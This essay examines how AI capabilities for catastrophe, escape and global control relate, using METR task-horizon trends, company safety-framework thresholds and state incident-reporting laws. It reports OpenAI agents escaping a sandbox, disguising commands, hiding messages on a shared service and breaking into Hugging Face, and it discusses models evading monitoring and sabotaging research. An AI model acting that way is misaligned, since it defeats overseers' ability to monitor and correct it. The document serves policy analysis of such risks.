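Correlation makes the worst combination about 11 times as likely, but it also more than doubles the chance that the system has none of the capabilities, from 0.343 to 0.7. The expected number of capabilities is 0.9 either way. Someone who fears only a complete takeover therefore has more reason to worry if the capabilities go together, while someone who thinks any one of them would be a disaster has less.

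Correlation also determines how much we can learn from a test. Suppose evaluators establish that the system can escape. The probability that it could take control is still 0.3 if the capabilities are independent, but becomes 1 if they are perfectly correlated. If evaluators instead find that the system cannot escape, they can conclude that it also lacks the other two capabilities if the correlation is perfect, but they learn nothing about those capabilities if all three are independent.

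The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes, and the three probabilities are unlikely to be equal. If a system able to take control could almost always cause a catastrophe too, the ability to take control can hardly be more likely than the ability to cause a catastrophe. It is probably much less likely, because a system could cause a catastrophe in many ways that would not let it rule.

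### How long a gap might last

Even if the capabilities arrive separately, they might arrive so close together that the order hardly matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a measure that gives a rough way to think about this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much faster than a person would.

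Suppose that a lasting escape requires a horizon of 40 hours and global control requires one of 320 hours. If the horizon doubles every T months, the time between the two thresholds is

T × log₂(320 ÷ 40) = T × 3,

because an eightfold increase takes three doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, the gap closes in about 11 months. The longer-term trend was slower. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that pace the gap would take 21 months to close.

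The result depends on the ratio between the thresholds and on the speed of progress, but not on any model's exact horizon, which is less certain than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster pace, an error of that size would move the estimated date of each threshold by about four months, but the gap between them would stay the same if the error affected both equally.

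But a factor of eight may be much too small. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in several fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If models were a thousand times further from the horizon needed for control than from the one needed for escape, they would need about ten more doublings for control than for escape. Those doublings would take three years at the faster pace and almost six at the slower one.

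Progress on real work may also be slower than progress on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that the AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor stayed at 33, AI would reach both thresholds about a year and a half later, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the gap between them would stay the same. But Naam finds that the discrepancy is growing, which suggests that the horizon for real work doubles more slowly. The gap between the thresholds would then last longer too.

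### Why task length is a poor measure of power

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each step represents the same amount of increase. A model whose horizon is eight times as long is not eight times as capable, let alone eight times as powerful. There may be no important difference between 40-hour and 320-hour tasks, or some skill essential to politics may appear only in much longer tasks.

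The tasks are also unlike most of what a ruler does. METR's main set consists mostly of self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes newer tests that call for more judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

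A 50 percent success rate is also less useful in politics than in programming, because the organisers of a failed coup are usually imprisoned and can't try again as a programmer can. Repeated attempts might not help much anyway. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on about another third. Many of its failures therefore came from a lack of ability rather than bad luck.

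Gaining physical power takes time, however fast an AI can think. Concrete has to set, viruses have to grow, and a factory that makes robots needs machines that someone else has to deliver. An AI might plan a self-sufficient industry in an afternoon but wait years for people to build the first part.

Political power also depends on other people. An AI gains it when soldiers obey, officials cooperate and rivals give way, and any of them can change their minds in response to what the AI does. The rivals may also have AIs that are improving just as fast. If the time horizons of every side's AIs doubled, all sides could carry out longer projects, but none would necessarily gain power over the others.

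## How thresholds in safety frameworks and laws divide the three

Developers and governments have to set rules before anyone knows how closely the abilities to cause a catastrophe, escape containment and take over the world are linked. When they choose which abilities should trigger extra precautions, they are also guessing which ones an AI could have without the others. The largest companies mostly set thresholds for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe. Separate thresholds for escape once existed but have largely disappeared, and none of the main frameworks has a threshold for taking control of the world.

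### How a capability threshold works

A threshold combines a threat model (an account of how an AI could lead to harm), a level of ability at which the threat becomes serious, a way of testing for that level, and a required response. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses the risk that AI will make attacks with known biological or chemical agents more frequent. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices with basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating such agents, meaning more help than the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI tests for this before release. If a model reaches the High level, the company must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and tight security while developing it.

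A model reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it could complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human help. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough.

Testing is the hardest part, because most tests are much easier than the dangerous task. As with RepliBench, failing a test is therefore more informative than passing it. OpenAI accepts this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws. It also treats any single measurement as a lower bound on a model's ability, since better tools or instructions might draw out more. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

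Anthropic has made its required response less strict. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

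A response can also fail in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in these safeguards, from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026.

### What the frameworks name

The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A system crosses the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need for a novel weapon whose effects could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

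Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings concerns sabotage. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely, irreversibly. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind AIs used inside AI companies. These AIs could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. The remaining threshold is for automated research and development (R&D).

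OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of the company's approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds three tiers for loss of control.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its exploratory approach to misalignment is based on whether a model understands its situation and hides its actions well enough that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but leaves each developer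 to define its own risk tiers.

| Framework | Catastrophic harm | Escape | Durable global control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Lower and higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Not named; the misalignment threshold covers subterfuge and sabotage | Not named; the R&D threshold mentions disruption to the global balance of power |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High and Critical levels for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | No level; replication is a topic for research | Not named; Critical self-improvement mentions risks to human control |
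| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Three tiers each for cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction | Evading detection at tier 2; gaining resources against active opposition at tier 3 | Not named |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | No level for replication; exploratory levels for stealth | Not named; undermining human control comes closest |
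| EU Code of Practice | Weapons and cyber offence, with tiers set by developers | Part of loss of control, with tiers set by developers | Not named; part of it could fall under loss of control |

"Catastrophe" also means different things in these documents. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In its legal framework, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic gives no number, and describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harm, such as an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. Sotala's figure of ten million deaths is 200,000 times the legal threshold, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the law while being far from able to cause a catastrophe in Sotala's sense.

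OpenAI's tiers for loss of control tie escape to general competence. To reach tier 2, a model must have roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and be able to evade several kinds of monitoring reliably. To reach tier 3, it must be better than the best human experts at most complex projects and stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading human control. OpenAI gives the ability to acquire resources "against active countermeasures" as an example.

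A small model that was excellent at copying itself but poor at most other work would seem to reach neither tier, even if its copies were very hard to remove. The tiers therefore work best if a model's escape skills improve along with its other skills. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement, and expects that they may change substantially.

### Why autonomous replication lost its place

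All three companies included autonomous replication in their early frameworks. Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, had a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind had removed that level by 2025.

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, for any model that reached its threshold for autonomous replication. That month, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities, which would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had originally chosen replication to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought replication at the levels it had considered called for ASL-3. The same update introduced a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

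OpenAI followed in April 2025. Its earlier framework had a single category, Model Autonomy, which the company split into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Only self-improvement became a tracked category. To be tracked, a capability has to create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that self-improvement posed a distinct risk of this kind, because a rapid acceleration in AI would be hard to follow and might be irreversible. It considered the threat models for the other two less mature and made those capabilities "research categories" for further study.

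These decisions are reasonable if escape without harm is not a catastrophe. A model that makes a few copies of itself on forgotten computers is alarming mainly because of what the copies might do next. Hacking, biological weapons and faster AI research lead to large harms more directly, so a company with limited time for testing has reason to measure them first.

OpenAI's definition makes it almost impossible to find replication without other dangerous capabilities. A model has to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. It has to do this without using capabilities that OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking. The worm built by Guan and colleagues spread by breaking into machines, so OpenAI would presumably count its abilities under cybersecurity. A model that copied itself without hacking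 or doing severe harm wouldn't meet the definition either.

Much of the concern about escape has moved into other categories. OpenAI's cybersecurity category warns that a model able to act alone for long periods and bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. High cybersecurity capability therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, as well as safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's concern has shifted from escape to sabotage from inside. By May 2025 the company was arguing that the threats from AI able to do research generally involved such sabotage and did not depend on anyone stealing the model's weights.

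This shift fits METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment inside a company, but it leaves a gap for open-weight models. A developer's internal monitoring doesn't cover copies that other people run, and a threshold based on the speed of the developer's own research doesn't measure how well those copies can maintain themselves.

### Karnofsky's tripwires

Companies announced their first thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. In December 2024, Karnofsky tried to supply this reasoning for six tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A tripwire is an ability that would trigger strong and possibly expensive precautions, including a delay if the other precautions weren't ready. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

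| Tripwire | Anthropic in 2026 | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Lower weapons threshold | High |
| Helping a moderately resourced state to develop far more damaging weapons of this kind | Higher weapons threshold, roughly | Critical, roughly |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | None | None; OpenAI handles persuasion elsewhere |
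| Raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | None | Critical, roughly |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | None | High, roughly |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Automated R&D threshold | Critical, with an earlier High level |

The weapons and research tripwires have lasted best. Anthropic's omission of cybersecurity from its list is harder to defend after a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but calls the omission odd and thinks that in practice the company has to deal with them. Karnofsky thought the case for extreme damage from hacking was probably weaker than for some of the other risks, and cited an estimate that the 2017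 NotPetya attack caused $10 billion in damage.

None of the six tripwires is for escape or control. Karnofsky mentions evading oversight only in a list of further possibilities, together with planning and coordination. The criteria for choosing tripwires help explain this. Each capability had to pose a plausible threat, call for precautions difficult enough to require advance planning, and have a chance of emerging fairly soon. The threat had to carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. The description also had to be specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could realistically run.

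For biological weapons, a limit eval might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. The later trial by Hong and colleagues used a similar method on a smaller scale. Researchers could also design a limit eval for escape, perhaps by placing a model in a realistic network while a skilled team tries to remove it. They could not design one for global control, because no test network contains rival governments. A set of thresholds that evaluators can test will therefore leave out global control, even if people fear it most.

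Karnofsky left some abilities out because another tripwire could serve as a proxy or an early warning for them. He relies mainly on the tripwire for AI research, because automated research might make many other dangers emerge at almost the same time. Anthropic gives the same reason for its own AI research threshold.

A single threshold for automated AI research can give warning of escape and control only if AI systems can do that research before they gain the skills needed for either. But the small models that copied themselves in the 2026 tests were not automated researchers, so at least a limited ability to escape can come earlier.

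### Degrees of loss of control

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but people also need a way to describe how bad the result would be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose three degrees of loss of control, based on an event's severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it would be to interrupt the harm).

A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control can cause great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded loss of control with the economic threshold that American agencies use to identify events of national importance.

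The attack on Hugging Face looks like a deviation on this scale, because the damage was limited and people stopped it within days. A pandemic that killed ten million people before doctors brought it under control would count as bounded.

In principle, the two axes, severity and persistence, can vary independently. A pandemic could be very severe but end within two years, while an AI could take permanent control of a minor public service and do little harm. But severity and persistence rise together across the three degrees, so neither example has an obvious place among them.

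The evidence behind the scheme doesn't separate severity from persistence either. Stix and colleagues charted 12 scenarios from the literature and used economic impact as a stand-in for both, so an expensive event will tend to score highly on each. They also left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, but an AI that ruled permanently without killing many people would be the clearest case of persistence without mass harm.

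Stix and colleagues focus their practical advice on where an AI is used, what resources it can reach and what it may do with them. Operators can control these today, whereas researchers still understand little about which capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control. They recommend giving an AI only the permissions its task requires, asking what each available resource would let it do, and being especially careful in settings such as the military, critical infrastructure and AI research.

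They warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could acquire, enough ability and access to cause loss of control once something goes wrong, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Because a malfunction could be enough, aligning AI would not remove the danger completely, so they want people to keep limiting access even if alignment research succeeds.

Any threshold based on capability alone has a serious weakness, because a model's test scores stay the same when somebody gives it more dangerous access. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI partly addresses this because it includes how much people rely on a system and what assets it can reach, so a company could cross that threshold by using an existing model in a new role.

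### Which thresholds companies have reached

Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as having crossed thresholds, starting with biology.

| Date | Company and model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Applied ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out the weapons threshold then in force |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
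| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as reaching the lower weapons threshold |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Judged not to have crossed the higher weapons threshold |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, research as a whole | Declared the automated R&D threshold met |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, like its successors, met the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one. According to gentic.news, it introduced protections for both thresholds anyway. The site argues that gaps in measurement bias companies towards concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

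The R&D decision followed months of uncertainty. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Under the current policy, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation.

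Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective each year, the doubled rate would be

9 × 9 = 81

times a year. Doubling the productivity of researchers would not necessarily achieve this.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic disclosed, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had concluded with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the earlier one was about that model alone.

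Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by early November.

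Outsiders cannot fully check the November decision, because METR had to leave forecasts about future models out of its public assessment. But waiting for proof instead of relying on forecasts could mean acting too late, because by the time a test shows that progress has accelerated, the company has already done the research that caused it.

Biology came first in this record, followed by hacking and then AI research. That order is weak evidence that the capabilities are separable. Even if all three depended only on a single general ability, with thresholds at, say, 3, 5 and 8 on some scale, companies would announce the crossings one at a time as that ability rose, only because they had set the thresholds at different levels.

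The companies set the thresholds at very different levels. The lower weapons threshold concerns helping someone with an undergraduate science degree, while the R&D threshold involves replacing a leading company's entire research staff or doubling the pace of its progress. The companies also accepted different kinds of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic applied several biological and cybersecurity safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a threshold had been crossed, whereas Anthropic declared the R&D threshold met because it expected it to be crossed.

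Abilities without a threshold do not appear in the record of announced crossings. Anthropic's old autonomy testing checked whether models could do software tasks that take an expert between two and eight hours. The best public models can now do much longer ones. If Anthropic had kept a formal threshold at the old level, it would probably have announced that crossing well before the one for R&D. The published order of crossings would then look different, even though models would be no better at escaping.

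Stronger evidence would be two models with opposite strengths, such as a specialised biology model that could help with weapons but not write software, and a programming model that could write software but not help with weapons. No single scale of ability could explain both. Comparing the record with METR's tests gives a little evidence of this kind. Companies were treating models as potentially dangerous in biology by mid-2025, but METR found in early 2026 that agents could not keep a large rogue deployment running. A model may therefore be able to help a person towards a catastrophe before it can sustain an escape, though this does not show how soon the second ability will follow.

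### When an escape counts in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

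Under the Act, evading control is therefore one way to cause a catastrophe but not a catastrophe by itself. An AI that escaped, copied itself around the world and stayed free for years would create a catastrophic risk only if harm on the required scale were foreseeable.

Developers must normally report "critical safety incidents", which are defined in a separate list, to the state within 15 days. The list includes loss of control of a model, and obtaining or altering a model's weights without authorisation, if either leads to death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, provided it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it is exempt.

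Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, claims that OpenAI's July incident would not have triggered reporting under the laws of California, Illinois or New York, but gives no legal argument for this. Only California's law was in force at the time. The Illinois and New York laws take effect at the start of 2027, so the claim about them is hypothetical.

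Under California's law, Bailey is right about every kind of incident that requires physical harm, because there is no report that the agents injured anyone or came close to causing $1 billion in damage. It is less clear whether the provision on deception applies. Some agents disguised their commands, and many used a shared service as a secret message board despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. ExploitGym tests hacking, so OpenAI could not easily claim that the test was designed to make agents deceive the company.

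On the other hand, the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and they seldom reasoned about deceiving people. A lawyer could argue that they broke through OpenAI's controls openly rather than subverting them by deception. Even if they did deceive OpenAI, somebody would have to decide whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Cotra's view that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover suggests that it did, but the agents' motive was narrow, so it may not have. Bailey's claim is plausible for California but too confident. He made it on July 27, before investigators had described the disguised commands.

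New York came closer to treating an escape as an incident in itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, listed the escape of model weights and a model's acting without a user's request as safety incidents, but only if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the Act after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) puts the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident at 72 hours, which is much shorter than California's but doesn't widen the range of incidents that developers must report.

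The Illinois law is similar, and also requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit doesn't have to wait for a reportable incident, so auditors could in principle find the sort of warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

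The EU's Code of Practice gives escape more weight. It asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, even if nobody has died, and it counts a model's exfiltration of its own weights as such a breach. There is a stronger case for reporting the July attack under this rule than under California's, although the Code mainly covers models on the European market and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

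A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control most broadly. Its definition, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes an AI behaving contrary to its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope or subverting its oversight. The July incident would clearly qualify, but so might a chatbot that ignored a request to keep its answer short. This breadth might do little harm in the bill itself, which would have the Department of Energy assess how likely such scenarios are. If the same definition triggered reports, it would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. California's definition could leave them unaware of a serious escape until someone was hurt.
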